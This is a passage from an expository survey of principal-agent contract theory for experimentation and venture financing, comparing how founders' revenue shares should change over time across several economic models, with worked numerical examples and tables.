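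In one of the paper's plotted examples, the cost is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, each test has a 40% chance of revealing this when the agent is skilled and a 20% chance when he is unskilled. After three tests that find nothing, the chance that the cost is high is 18% if the agent is skilled and 34% if he is unskilled. Suppose that each unit costs 1 or 2 to make. A skilled agent who pretended to be unskilled would then be paid 1.34 per unit while expecting each unit to cost 1.18. Without the production stage, he could not profit from this difference.

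The principal therefore has to pay a skilled agent extra to admit his skill. That can tempt an unskilled agent to pose as skilled, even though he risks having to produce at a loss if his tests find nothing. When both temptations matter, she has to pay both agents a rent and should tie each one's to a result the other is relatively unlikely to reach.

For the skilled agent, this is a discovery in the first test, which he is twice as likely to make. For the unskilled agent, it comes at the end of testing, but the best result to reward depends on the number of tests:

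| Number of tests | Skilled agent's chance of a first discovery in the last test, relative to the unskilled agent's | Skilled agent's chance of finding nothing in any test, relative to the unskilled agent's | What she should reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | Failure |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 | Success in the last test |

Expensive tests shorten the testing phase, so the principal pays for failure when tests are expensive and for a last-minute success when they are cheap. Khalil and colleagues suggest oil drilling as an example of expensive testing and online advertising as an example of cheap testing.

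The 2020 model addresses the objection about idling mainly by assuming that the principal can see whether the agent runs the tests. It is meant for work such as a surgeon's diagnoses, which follow set protocols and leave records. The model also covers an agent who can hide a discovery. The principal then has to pay him enough in every period to report it, but the unskilled agent's largest reward still comes at the end.

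### A payment for failure that works like a salary

In *Rewarding success and failure*, Khalil and colleagues add hidden effort. Success now means discovering that the cost is low, and the agent privately knows how likely this is. An idle agent cannot succeed, so paying for failure seems especially risky.

If tests are inaccurate and effort is costly enough, the principal pays only for success. The bonuses that make the agent work are then so large that neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic agent gains by lying about what he knows. When tests are very accurate, these bonuses are small, and both agents may be tempted to lie. In that case, if even the optimistic agent is not too confident, the principal also rewards the pessimistic agent, but not the optimistic one, for failing. She pays this reward after the last test, and only if every test has failed.

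To keep the pessimistic agent working, she raises his bonus for success at every date by the amount he gets for failing every test. If that amount is 3, a bonus that would have been 10 becomes 13. He therefore receives 3 whatever happens, and success is still worth 10 more than failure. The payment for failure is in effect a fixed salary on top of his bonuses, so it gives him no reason to idle.

The principal uses a salary because it is worth the same to the optimistic agent and the pessimistic one. A larger bonus would be worth more to the optimistic agent, just as a higher share was worth more to the able founder in Halac and colleagues' model.

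The principal no longer has this reason to pay for failure if she hires a separate firm to run the tests. That firm has no production costs to misstate, so she pays it only for success.

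## The case for a constant share, or for another instrument

Every contract so far requires the investor to know what the founder can do and how much effort the work takes him. If a period of work takes effort worth 0.022 to him instead of 0.020, the 34.4% share at the end of the rising contract is too small to get him to make a fifth attempt after four failures. The contracts also assume that the founder works out what every later share is worth to him before he starts. Other models drop these assumptions, or assume that the investor cannot vary the share at all.

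### A share that works whatever the founder can do

Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) assumes the principal knows only some of the agent's options and cannot put probabilities on the rest. She judges each contract by its worst case, the lowest average profit it could earn her, whatever other options he has.

Suppose the investor knows of one method the founder can use, which produces 100 for certain and costs him 16 in effort. If he had no other method, she could give him 16% and keep 84. But a 16% share would only cover his effort, so he might prefer an effortless method that produces almost nothing.

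At 40%, the known method is worth 24 to him. He will choose another method only if it is worth at least as much, so it has to produce at least 60 on average. The investor keeps 60% of that, or 36. In general, a share s guarantees her

(1 − s)·(100 − 16/s)

which is largest when s is the square root of 16/100, or 40%. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, gives Carroll's general rule. The best share is √(c/y), where c is the cost of the known method and y its expected output. If the principal knows several methods, she uses the one with the largest √y − √c.

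Carroll proves that no other contract guarantees the investor more. Suppose she instead kept the first 60 and gave the founder everything above it. He would still get 40 for using the known method. He might also have a free gamble with a 2.6% chance of producing 1,000, which would be worth 24.4 to him under this contract. He would take it, and she would earn 1.6 on average. Under a 40% share, the gamble is worth only 10.4 to him, so he would decline it. A fixed share protects her because she always earns one and a half times what he does.

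If the founder has only the known method, the protection is unnecessary and reduces what the investor keeps from 84 to 60.

### Learning what the agent can do

Carroll's model has a single period, so its fixed share is constant across output levels, not over time. Liu adds a second period. The principal hires one agent, sees which method he uses and what it costs him, and then offers a contract to a second agent. Liu acknowledges that assuming the principal can see this much is a strong assumption.

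What she learns depends on how the two agents' options are related. If the options are unrelated, she learns nothing useful and offers Carroll's share both times. If the second agent can do everything the first could, and perhaps more, she can add the method the first agent used to her list and apply Carroll's rule again. If both agents have the same options, she also learns that no other method would have paid the first agent better, because he would have used it.

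In this last case, a complicated first contract can make a complicated second contract worthwhile. Liu nevertheless proves that in all three cases the principal can do no better than to offer a percentage of output in both periods. (When the options are identical and she knows several methods at the start, the proof needs a further condition on their costs.)

The percentage can change from one agent to the next. When the second agent's options include all of the first's and the principal knows one method, Liu finds that the first share should be larger than Carroll's, because a larger share makes the first agent's choice more informative in the worst case. With the method above and a weight of 0.8 on the second period, Liu's equations give a first share of about 44%. If the first agent uses the known method, the second is offered 40%. The second share falls to 23% if the first agent reveals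 a method that produces 73 and costs 4, and rises to 50% if he reveals one that produces 400 and costs 100.

Liu's result therefore supports paying the agent a simple percentage, but it supports keeping that percentage constant over time only when there is nothing to learn. It also relies on replacing the agent after the first period. A founder who stayed for both periods would have a reason to hide a cheap method, since using it could cut his later share.

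### Why debt keeps the agent searching

Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, keep Carroll's assumption that the principal judges a contract by its worst case, but let the agent try several projects in turn. The agent pays to learn what each project yields, stops when he likes, and hands over one result. The principal knows only one of the agent's projects and sees only the result he hands over. In this setting, debt replaces a fixed share as the best contract.

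Suppose the known project costs the founder 10 to try and yields either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A 20% share just covers that cost, since half of 20 is 10. But he may also have a safe project that costs nothing to try. If it yields 5, his share is 1, and success with the known project would only raise his pay from 1 to 20. Trying it would then add half of 19, or 9.5, to his expected pay, which is less than the cost of 10, so he stops and the investor gets 4.

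Now suppose the investor keeps the first 80 of any result and the founder gets the rest, which is a debt of 80. The risky project still pays the founder 20 if it succeeds, but a safe result of 5 pays him nothing, so he has no reason to settle for it.

| Contract | Investor's profit, no safe project | With a safe 5 | With a safe 60 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% share | 40 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
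| 40% share | 30 | 31.5 | 36 | 30 |
| Debt of 80 | 40 | 42.5 | 70 | 40 |

The best fixed share in this example is 40%, and it still ends the search too soon. Once the founder has a safe 60, trying the risky project would add 20 on average and cost 10. The founder would receive only 8 of that 20, which is less than the cost, so he stops. Wu's founder opens too few approaches for the same reason.

The debt of 80 comes from the project's index, the result in hand at which trying the project is no longer worth its cost. It solves

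cost = expected excess of the project's yield over the index

which here is 10 = 0.5 × (100 − 80). A debt at this level leaves the founder just willing to try the known project. Any safe result that stops him must be above 80, and then the investor collects the full 80. (He is exactly indifferent about the risky project in the example, so in practice she would set the debt slightly lower.)

In Carroll's model, a similar contract failed because the founder gambled instead of using the known method. In a search, he can gamble first and still try the known project if he loses, so the gamble does no harm. Durandard and colleagues conclude that the principal should worry about an agent who settles too early rather than one who takes too many risks.

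Many contracts give the same guarantee. Each must leave the principal at least the known project's net value, here 40, before the agent gets anything, and the agent's expected pay from that project must equal its cost. For example, the investor could keep the first 40 and two thirds of the rest. Durandard and colleagues recommend this mixture of debt and equity when the principal might misreport or neglect the proceeds, as a publisher might. They recommend capping the agent's pay if he dislikes risk, and using pure debt if he can try the same project repeatedly.

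These results don't determine how the share should change over time. In most of the earlier models, every success has the same size, R, so a share of 34.4% and a debt of 65.6% of R are the same contract. The choice between them matters only when successes differ in size. The search model also has no discounting or deadline, so the date of a result doesn't matter in it.

### An agent who looks back instead of ahead

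Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, assume that the principal knows the agent's options but the agent chooses among them by trial and error. The agent could be a new employee or an intern, for example, who gradually learns what effort earns. The agent repeats the same task over many rounds, and a success does not end the work.

The agent's regret is how much better he would have done by choosing the single best action in every round. He is a no-regret learner if his average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time. Many common learning rules achieve this by keeping a running total of what each action would have earned and rarely choosing an action whose total is well below the highest. Guruganesh and colleagues call such rules mean-based.

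In their example, success is worth 1 and the founder has three levels of effort. Full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds, half effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and idling costs nothing and never succeeds. The best constant share earns the investor 1/3 per round. She can get this by offering the founder either a one-third share, which induces half effort, or a two-thirds share, which induces full effort.

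She does better by paying slightly more than two thirds for half of the rounds and then nothing. Over 120 rounds, the approximate results are:

| Rounds | Share | Founder's effort | Investor's profit | Founder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 2/3 | Full | 20 | 10 |
| 61–120 | 0 | Half | 30 | −10 |
| All | | | 50 | 0 |

A constant share would have earned her 40. When the payments stop, the running totals for full and half effort are almost equal, at about 10. Each further round lowers the full-effort total by 1/2 but the half-effort total by only 1/6. So the founder drops to half effort and keeps working without pay until that total reaches zero in round 120. A founder who looked ahead would have stopped in round 61.

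Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, when each round either succeeds or fails, no other sequence of shares earns the principal more against a mean-based learner. Such a learner responds to the average share he has been offered so far. While that average is falling, any payment only delays the fall, and the principal gains most from a delay when the agent is working hardest, so she should make all her payments at the start. The proof also covers rounds with more than two possible results if she can only scale one payment scheme up or down. Without that restriction, a free-fall contract may not be best. In one example it earns at most 0.753 per round, while another sequence earns at least 0.764.

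Both sides are sometimes better off than under a constant share, even counting the unpaid rounds. This can happen when a constant share would induce only a little effort and the generous early share makes the work much more valuable.

A more careful learner would avoid this. The founder in the table has no regret by the usual measure, because no single action would have earned him more than zero over the 120 rounds. But he would have saved 10 by idling whenever he chose half effort. An agent with no swap regret learns to avoid this kind of mistake too. Guruganesh and colleagues note that no changing contract beats the best constant one against that agent. This is the clearest argument for a constant share in their model, but it depends on how the agent learns.

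The principal's advantage also depends on knowing when the relationship will end. If the founder's rounds continued to 240 and the investor still paid nothing, he would idle from round 121 and she would finish with 50, compared with 80 from a constant share. She could start paying again, but she would first have to raise the average share she had let fall.

Guruganesh and colleagues measure uncertainty about the end date by the ratio of the latest possible end to the earliest. For any percentage gain over the constant share, there is a ratio beyond which no contract can guarantee that gain at every possible end date. Some smaller gain can still be guaranteed if a changing contract helps at all when the end date is known. A principal who has little idea how long the work will last therefore gives up little by keeping the share constant.

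### Setting limits instead of paying

Yingni Guo's *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (2016) studies a model without payments. The agent values success more than the principal does, so he wants to explore for longer. He also has private information about how promising the project is. The principal can order him to stop and, unlike in most of the models above, can see whether he is exploring.

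Suppose the investor wants to stop when the belief falls to 0.10, as before, but the founder would continue until it fell to 0.05. Only the founder knows the initial belief. The investor could ask him, but with no money at stake he would report whichever belief gave him the most time.

Guo's solution is a cutoff. The investor picks an initial belief, updates it after each failure, and lets the founder do as he likes until the belief falls to her limit. If she starts with a belief of 0.50, he may fail ten times.

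| Founder's initial belief | Failures before he would stop | Failures before she would stop him, if she knew his belief | Failures under the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 17 | 10 |

A pessimistic founder can stop when he wants, and he explores for too long. The most optimistic founder has to stop earlier than even the investor would like. A later limit would help him, but it would also give more time to founders with middling beliefs, who would waste some of it. In Guo's model the project can succeed more than once, and each success raises the calculated belief and gives the agent more time.

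The cutoff determines how long the agent explores, as a timed share does in other models, but it could not make a reluctant agent work. It suits an agent who is too eager, such as a scientist who would keep a favorite project going on someone else's budget.

### Paying with information

In *Paying with information* (Kaya, 2023), the principal is a start-up owner with no cash, who hires a designer for a share of the future income and cannot change the share later. She can see whether he works, but his main temptation is to leave for a well-paid job elsewhere. She also controls how much they both learn about the project by deciding how thoroughly to test each piece of work he completes. In the timed-share models, by contrast, only the agent's work can change how fast news arrives.

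Suppose the designer could earn 100 elsewhere over the year, and working hard costs him another 50. If the product idea is good and he works all year, the project yields 240. If the idea is bad, the project yields 120 however hard he works. The two cases are equally likely. Finishing the project is always worthwhile, but working hard is worthwhile only if the idea is good.

The owner could offer him 62.5%. If the idea is good, that share is worth 150, which just covers his costs. He would accept only if she tested the idea fully at once, and he would leave if it was bad. She would earn 90 half the time, or 45 on average.

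Alternatively, the owner could offer the designer 71.4% and reveal gradually whether the idea is good. After about seven weeks, his job elsewhere would pay only 85.7 for the rest of the year, the same as his share of a bad project, so from then on he would stay even if he knew the idea was bad. Until then, the owner runs tests that can prove the idea is good but not that it is bad, and that reveal just enough to make it worthwhile for him to continue. She earns 51.4 on average, although the designer wastes seven weeks of hard work if the idea is bad.

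Kaya proves that the owner always chooses one of these two plans. The owner prefers the slow plan when losing the designer would waste more than his needless effort would. In the example, losing him would waste 20, while seven weeks of needless effort would waste about 7.

The fixed share is a constraint in this model, not a recommendation. Kaya points out that if the owner could adjust it without cost, she would test the idea at once and have no need to slow the news. She would start at 62.5% and raise the share to 83.3% if the idea proved bad, just enough to keep the designer from leaving. Her average profit would then be 55, so in this example controlling the news recovers nearly two thirds of what she loses by being unable to change the share.

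## What does the agent lose when he succeeds?

Two models of the founder's five-period project use the same beliefs, prize and cost k, but his share falls over time in one and rises in the other. In Bergemann and Hege's model, k is money he can pocket, and his share falls from 37.0% to 34.4% when δ is 0.9. In the model of Halac and colleagues, k is effort he can avoid, and his share rises from 30.8% to 34.4% at the same δ.

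Li derives the same rising rule without an upfront fee or hidden ability, in a benchmark where the principal can see whatever the agent discovers. Those two features of the second model therefore don't explain the difference, which leaves the nature of k as the explanation.

### An allowance that stops

We can treat the founder who can pocket the money as receiving an allowance of k in every period that the project runs and bearing a cost of k in every period that he works. The two cancel when he works, so he is k better off if he doesn't, exactly as in Bergemann and Hege's model. The founder who works at home on his own computer bears the same cost of work but has no allowance.

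Success stops the allowance. The current period's k has already arrived by then, so he loses only the later payments. With n periods left, counting the current one, they are worth k(δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1)) today. If b is the share that keeps the founder without an allowance working, the founder with one needs

s = b + (k/R)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1))

With this addition, he gets the full value of the allowance whatever he does, either monthly or as part of his reward for success. The allowance therefore cancels out when he compares plans, so he makes the same choices as the founder without an allowance.

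The incentive conditions of the two models lead to the same result. Each makes the founder indifferent between working now and working in the next period instead. Writing b′ and s′ for the next period's shares, the condition for spared effort is

q·p·R·b − k = δ(q·p·R·b′ − k)

and the one for diverted money is

q·p·R·s + δ(1 − q·p)k = k + δ·q·p·R·s′

The second has an extra δ·q·p·k, which is the next period's money multiplied by the chance that success now will cost him that money. Subtracting the first condition from the second and dividing by q·p·R gives

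s − b = δ(s′ − b′ + k/R)

The gap is zero in the last period, and working back from there produces the sum above. It holds in every period of the example:

| Period | Share when k is effort | Later funding lost by succeeding, as a share of R | Share when k is money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 6.2% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 4.9% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 3.4% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 33.9% | 1.8% | 35.7% |
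| 5 | 34.4% | 0.0% | 34.4% |

Neither paper reports this comparison, which is calculated from their published formulas. Without discounting, the third column would be 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0%, the intertemporal cost in Bergemann and Hege's breakdown of the share. The other two costs, static and informational, are the same for both founders.

The lost funding also affects how long the investor wants the project to run. From five periods of work she keeps 0.195 if k is effort but only 0.113 if k is money. The difference of 0.082 is the present value of five payments of k. The fifth period adds 0.0176 to the project's value. It raises what she must leave the founder by 0.0095 if k is effort. If k is money, the increase is 0.0131 larger, or 0.0226 in total, which is more than the period adds. An investor without rivals would therefore fund five periods if k is effort and four if k is money.

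### How much income turns the share around

Many founders are between these two cases. A founder may draw a modest salary that ends with the project, or enjoy running a company. Let z be the value to him of each further period the project runs, while k remains what he gains by not working. The same argument then applies with z in place of k in the added term.

From one period to the next, pessimism raises b and the shorter remaining time lowers the added term. If z equals k, b rises by 1.20 percentage points between the first two periods and the added term falls by 1.31, so the two changes almost cancel. Between the last two periods, b rises by only 0.49 points and the added term falls by 1.80.

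In the example, the founder's share rises throughout if z is less than about 27% of k, and falls throughout if z is more than about 92% of k. In between, it rises and then falls. Bergemann and Hege's founder loses all of k, which is just above the upper limit, so his share falls throughout.

The investor could also promise to pay the allowance k in all five periods, even if the founder succeeds in the first. He then loses no allowance by succeeding, so the rising shares are enough. Both expect to receive the same amounts as under the falling shares, because she now pays him as allowance what she would otherwise have paid as part of his share. A rising or a falling share can therefore provide the same incentives, depending on what else the contract pays after success.

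### Today's share and later needs

In Wu's model, a founder who searches among many approaches has no income from the project to lose, so lost income does not explain why his share falls. His contract still has the same structure as the one with a rising share.

The agent's need at a given date is the constant share that would be just enough to get him to do what the contract specifies for that date. When he chooses only whether to work, this is the one-period share. When he chooses how many approaches to open, it is Wu's incentive cost. In both models, today's share is a discounted average of the needs from today on.

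It follows that the share rises whenever it is above the current need, and falls whenever it is below. In separate periods,

next share − share now = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (share now − need now)

In continuous time, the share changes at a rate of r times the difference between the share and the need, where r is the discount rate. The founder who can only work or rest starts with a share of 30.8% and a need of 20.0%, so with δ at 0.9, his share rises by a ninth of the difference, or 1.2 points. In Wu's example with known difficulty, the founder starts with a share of 66.6% and a need of 67.4%, so his share at first falls at a rate of 0.8 points per period.

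The founder's need changes for different reasons in the two cases. If he can only work or rest, it grows as he becomes more pessimistic, and the investor can prevent this only by ending the project. If he searches among approaches to a problem of known difficulty, she could keep his need constant by asking for the same effort on each approach throughout. Instead, she lets it shrink so that she can pay him less for early success, which works only if he believes she will keep to the schedule.

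When the difficulty is unknown, both forces are at work, which is why Wu's share can fall, rise, or do both.

If a founder can pocket the money, his share equals the discounted average of his needs plus the value of the funding he would lose by succeeding. In the example, the average rises, but the value of the lost funding falls faster, so his share falls.

### When the work goes on after success

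If lost income matters this much, the contract should look different when the project continues after success. Lee, Fuchs and Dumav (2024), in *Exploitation Payoffs and Incentives for Exploration*, study a project with two phases. In the first, the founder tries to build a prototype of a product that may be impossible. If he succeeds, he and the investor exploit the discovery in the second phase by making and selling the product. As in the effort-cost model, he doesn't pocket the investor's money, and hidden effort is the only incentive problem before the breakthrough.

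Lee and colleagues summarize the second phase with a curve instead of modeling it in detail. The curve shows the most the investor can earn after the breakthrough for each value the founder's stake might have. If the breakthrough yields a fixed prize, every dollar the founder receives is a dollar less for the investor. In that case, she gives him the smallest reward that keeps him working, and this reward is larger the later he succeeds.

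The curve may instead rise at first and then fall. Lee and colleagues take this shape from several standard models of corporate finance. A founder with very little at stake is hard to discipline except by threatening to close the company, and carrying out that threat can destroy a sound business after a run of bad luck. Up to a point, the investor therefore earns more when the founder has more at stake.

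Let W* be the stake at which she earns the most. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any given deadline, at each date she should offer the larger of W* and the smallest sufficient reward. In the five-period project with δ at 0.9, a W* of 0.33 would give the founder stakes worth 0.330, 0.330, 0.331, 0.339 and 0.344. With a W* of 0.40, he would get 0.40 no matter when he succeeded.

In that last case he would work for less, but the investor doesn't want to pay him less because she would lose more in the second phase than she would save. Lee and colleagues show that the reward can be constant throughout the first phase even when the investor chooses the deadline. They compare this to contracts in which a venture capitalist promises an entrepreneur a fixed percentage of the company for reaching a milestone on time.

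A generous stake also makes a longer search cheaper. In the effort-cost model, adding a sixth period would force the investor to raise the founder's share in all five earlier periods. But if she already wants to give the founder 0.40, she has to raise only the sixth reward, to 0.405. Lee and colleagues prove that a project with this kind of second phase can have a longer first phase than one with a fixed prize, even if the investor would earn less from it at every possible stake.

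However, their explanation of why the share rises or falls over time is incomplete. They group Bergemann and Hege's model with others in which success yields a fixed prize, and argue that the reward then rises over time, contrary to what investors usually do. But in Bergemann and Hege's model, the founder's share of the prize falls if he is patient enough. The shape of the second phase determines whether the investor wants to pay more than she must. How the smallest sufficient reward changes over time also depends on what the founder gives up by succeeding.

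An extension of their own model supports this. Suppose that a good project can also succeed while the founder idles. Each further period is then worth something to him even if he idles, and he loses this value when he succeeds. Lee and colleagues divide the smallest sufficient reward into the same three costs as Bergemann and Hege. The intertemporal cost is zero if success requires effort and positive otherwise. If idling halves a good project's chance of success, this cost is the same as if the founder were pocketing money equal to his cost of effort.

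They prove that the smallest sufficient reward then falls as the deadline approaches, although it may rise first. In the founder's project, if a good project had a 10% chance of success in a period without work and a 20% chance in a period with work, the five shares would be 67.9%, 69.0%, 69.6%, 69.7% and 68.8%.

### When work brings more than success

An agent may also gain something from work that doesn't succeed. In Li's model, an agent such as a scientist developing a drug may privately find evidence that the project is good. Li's illustration has no discounting, and each period of work costs the agent 1. Work has a 50% chance of success on a good project and a 10% chance on a bad one. On a good project, it also has a 10% chance of producing the private evidence.

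If the principal could see the agent's findings, she would pay 3.68 for success in each of the first three periods, but only 2 once he had found something. Because she can't see them, he could hide a finding and keep working for the larger bonus. The best contract therefore doesn't depend on his reports. It pays 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for success in the first three periods, and 2 in every later period. An agent who has found nothing stops after the third period, and one who knows the project is good continues until he succeeds.

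A finding in the first period is worth 1.23 to the agent, because he can work for two more periods at bonuses well above the 2 he now needs. A finding in the second period is worth 0.84, and one in the third is worth nothing. This extra benefit from early work lets the principal pay less for early success. The bonus rises as the benefit disappears, even though the agent is perfectly patient.

Li also considers findings that arrive whether or not the agent works. The effect then reverses, because success may end the project before he receives a finding he would have gotten without working. He therefore needs a larger bonus to work, just as the founder did when success cut off his funding.

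### The models side by side

The table compares the main models by what the agent loses when he succeeds, apart from the chance to try for the prize again. In the first three rows, he loses a benefit that would have continued without any work, which pushes the share down over time. In the two rows on the estate agent and Wu's search among many approaches, he loses no such benefit, but the principal can save money on early successes by asking for less effort or exploration later.

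| Model | What the agent controls | What he loses by succeeding | How his reward for success changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and Hege | Whether to invest the money or pocket it | Later funding | Falls if he is patient; otherwise it can rise first or throughout |
| Klein | Whether to work honestly, fake a success or idle | Later chances to idle | Falls without discounting; rises if he is very impatient |
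| Lee and colleagues, fixed prize, success possible without effort | Whether to work | Later chances to succeed while idle | Falls near the deadline, sometimes after rising |
| Halac and colleagues, less able agent | Whether to work | No income | Rises; constant without discounting |
| Wu, one valid approach | How hard to work | No income | Rises |
| Li, private findings | Whether to work and what to report | No income, and work may bring a finding | Rises, then drops to a low constant level |
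| Lee and colleagues, company to run after success | Whether to work | No income, and he gains a stake in the company | Constant, at least at first if W* is large enough; may rise later |
| Mason and Välimäki's estate agent | How hard to work | No income | Falls |
| Wu, many approaches | How many approaches to open | No income | Falls if the difficulty is known; otherwise it can fall, rise or do both |
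| Manso | Which method to use | Nothing, because the job continues | Low for early success, high for late success |

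## Can the principal keep her promises?

Almost every contract in the table assumes that the investor can commit at signing to later revenue shares and funding. This assumption matters because the schedule that is best for her at signing may no longer be best for her after several failures.

### A promise to stop

Suppose that the founder can pocket the money, δ is 0.9, and the investor has no rivals and can fund as many periods as she likes. The best plan she can commit to is to fund four periods and then stop. But after four failures the belief is still 0.291, and a fifth attempt would succeed with probability 5.8%. It would cost her 0.020 in funding and another 0.020 in the founder's share, which leaves her 0.018. The founder would gain 0.020, so both would rather continue.

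A founder who sees this coming won't work for the shares in the four-period plan, because he now has a fifth period to wait for. She has to pay him more from the start:

| Last funded period | Founder's share in period 1 | Investor's expected profit when she signs | Her profit from one extra period, once the last one has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5% | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 37.0% | 0.113 | 0.009 |
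| 6 | 41.8% | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 46.9% | 0.082 | −0.005 |

When the principal signs the contract, she prefers the outcome in the first row of the table. But the last column is positive until the seventh failure, so she will keep going until then unless something stops her. Her profit falls from 0.118 to 0.082 if the founder expects this.

A written contract is little help here. A court enforces a promise when one side complains, and after the fourth failure neither side would, because both want the deal that the principal promised to refuse. The long contract that competing investors offer is easier to enforce. It loses them money in its last periods, but the founder will insist on his funding.

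In this example, the investor doesn't need to commit to the shares in advance. Each share is the smallest that keeps the founder working, given what comes later, so she would choose the same shares if she set them one period at a time, provided the project ended on the same date. The same is true of the rising shares for a founder whose only gain from shirking is saved effort, if the investor knows his ability. A deadline she can't move, such as the closing date of a grant, would therefore be enough commitment.

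### If the investor can see what the founder did

In *The Financing of Innovation*, a 2001 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2005, Bergemann and Hege ask what happens if a contract can cover only the current period. Each period the founder proposes a share, the investor pays k or refuses, and he then invests the money or pockets it. The project has no last date. Investors compete, so the founder offers just enough for the investor to break even, which leaves him a share of

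s = 1 − k/(q·p·R)

For the founder's project, this is 80% at a belief of 0.5 and 50% at a belief of 0.2. It equals 100% minus the one-period share, so it falls as fast as the one-period share rises. It falls because the investor puts in the same k each time and needs a larger part of R to get it back as success becomes less likely, not because of anything to do with motivating the founder. Funding ends at a belief of 0.2, the same limit as for one-period contracts.

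Because the share is constrained in this way, the founder's incentives have to come from how fast the money arrives, which depends on what the investor can see.

In what Bergemann and Hege call relationship financing, the principal is close enough to the company to know whether the founder invested the money, but she can't prove it in court. Her knowledge doesn't stop him from pocketing it. If he pockets this month's money, she knows that he made no attempt, so the project is exactly as promising as it was. Next month he returns with the same proposal. It would cover her outlay if he invested this time, so she has no reason to turn it down, and he can do the same every month.

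If the principal always paid, the founder could collect 0.02 per period forever without investing. With δ at 0.9, or an interest rate of 11.1% per period, that income is worth 0.18. At a belief of 0.3, the whole project is worth only 0.086 even if he runs it efficiently, so no share could make him prefer to invest.

The investor therefore has to slow the money down. In the model she accepts his proposals only some of the time, and when periods are very short, this amounts to funding him at a fraction of the full rate. She doesn't mind refusing, because she only breaks even when she accepts. The fraction is the one at which pocketing the money forever is worth exactly as much to him as honest work:

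funding rate = r·V/k

where r is the interest rate and V is what he expects to earn. Where funding is below the full rate, the formula for V in the founder's project becomes

V = q − 0.2 + 0.2·(1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(4q))

| Belief | Founder's share | V, if the investor can see | Funding rate, if she can see | Funding rate, if she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.161 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.082 | 46% | 100% |
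| 0.3 | 67% | 0.025 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0% | Funding ends |

As the belief approaches 0.2, the proceeds barely cover what the investor put in and what the founder could pocket. His earnings from honest work shrink towards zero, and any steady income from the project would be worth more to him than those earnings. So funding slows to almost nothing. At the full rate, the belief would take about two periods to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and about two more to reach 0.3. At the slower rates, it takes about three periods and then almost nine, and it never reaches 0.2.

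The founder's project would get full funding only at beliefs above about 0.52, so the investor holds money back from the first day. She does this because the founder can keep asking for money for as long as he has not succeeded, not because she doubts the project. If everyone knew the project was good but R was only 0.3, each attempt would bring in 0.06 on average and cost 0.02, yet she would still fund it at only 56% of the full rate.

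Some obvious remedies fail here. Letting the investor make the proposals changes nothing while funding is slow, because nothing is left to bargain over once she has recovered her outlay and the founder has enough to stay honest. Long contracts that the two can renegotiate help only if the project starts out promising enough for full funding, because she can then take a profit early and use it to pay for later attempts. The founder's project starts just below that level.

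The principal could instead threaten to fund the agent slowly from then on if he ever pockets the money. Bergemann and Hege show that for a project known to be good, such a threat could make full funding possible. But if he pocketed the money anyway, he would be better off if they both forgot the threat, and she would be no worse off, since she breaks even either way. Bergemann and Hege therefore rule out any arrangement in which the pair behave differently at the same belief when one way of behaving is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Slow funding is the only equilibrium that remains.

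### If the investor cannot see

Under arm's-length financing, the investor doesn't know whether the founder invested the money. If he pockets it, her belief that the project is good still falls, because she assumes he invested the money and had no success. After she has provided about seven periods' worth of money, her belief reaches 0.2 and she stops funding him.

If the founder says he has never actually tried, the principal can't check, and any founder who wanted more money could say the same. She refuses because she expects to lose money, so she would stop funding him even if she had never promised to.

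It comes at a price, because she again has to pay him for the optimism he gives up by trying. To invest today, he needs

q·p·s·R ≥ k + p·V

V is now what the agent can expect to earn from later rounds if he invests throughout. The term p·V has two parts. The first, q·p·V, compensates him for the later rounds that a success would end, and the second, (1 − q)·p·V, compensates him for the lost optimism. An investor who could watch him would not have to pay the second part.

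The founder's project meets this condition. At a belief of 0.5, the left side is 0.080. With full funding to the end, V is 0.207 and the right side is 0.061. The condition also holds at every later belief, so the principal never has to slow the funding. The founder's expected payoff is 0.207 when she can't observe his actions and 0.161 when she can, and she breaks even in both cases.

On other projects, arm's-length funding is slow at first and speeds up later. Generous funding near the end gives the founder a reason to delay at the beginning, and if he is very patient, it may be worth more to him than success now. If the interest rate is 1% per period and the initial belief is 0.9, the investor starts at 44% of the full rate under Bergemann and Hege's formulas. She is paying the full rate by the time the belief has fallen to 0.6, because less future funding is left to tempt him. Funding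 speeds up only when the prize R is above 4k/p, which is 0.4 in the example. With a smaller prize, funding can only slow down as the belief falls, as it does when she can watch him.

The 2001 paper concludes that the investor's ignorance is an advantage in general. It proves that the funding rate is at least as high at every belief under arm's-length financing, and calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses. The founder gains, since competition holds investors to zero profit.

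The abstract that Bergemann and Hege published in 2005 no longer ranks the two forms of financing. It describes a trade-off in which relationship financing suffers from a lack of commitment and arm's-length financing from information rents. The ranking had already disappeared from the abstract of their October 2004 revision. The trade-off is the safer conclusion, and the 2001 paper itself points out a case in which the ranking reverses. If the project's deadline is short enough, the founder can't keep starting again even when the investor watches him, so not watching him prevents little and she still pays the information rent.

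The ranking also requires that the investor not find out whether the founder has tried. If she could inspect the books when her belief reached 0.2, she might find that he had never tried, and she would then want to fund him again. If he expected an inspection, he would again have an endless income. The 2001 paper assumes that she can't switch to monitoring him, and suggests that she may lack the expertise to do so.

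### Why a bright future makes today expensive

In Hörner and Samuelson's model, the investor again can't see what the founder does and can't commit to future actions, but now she makes the offers. She keeps whatever she doesn't have to give him, so she bears the whole dynamic agency cost, which is the extra pay he needs today because of what he could earn after a failure.

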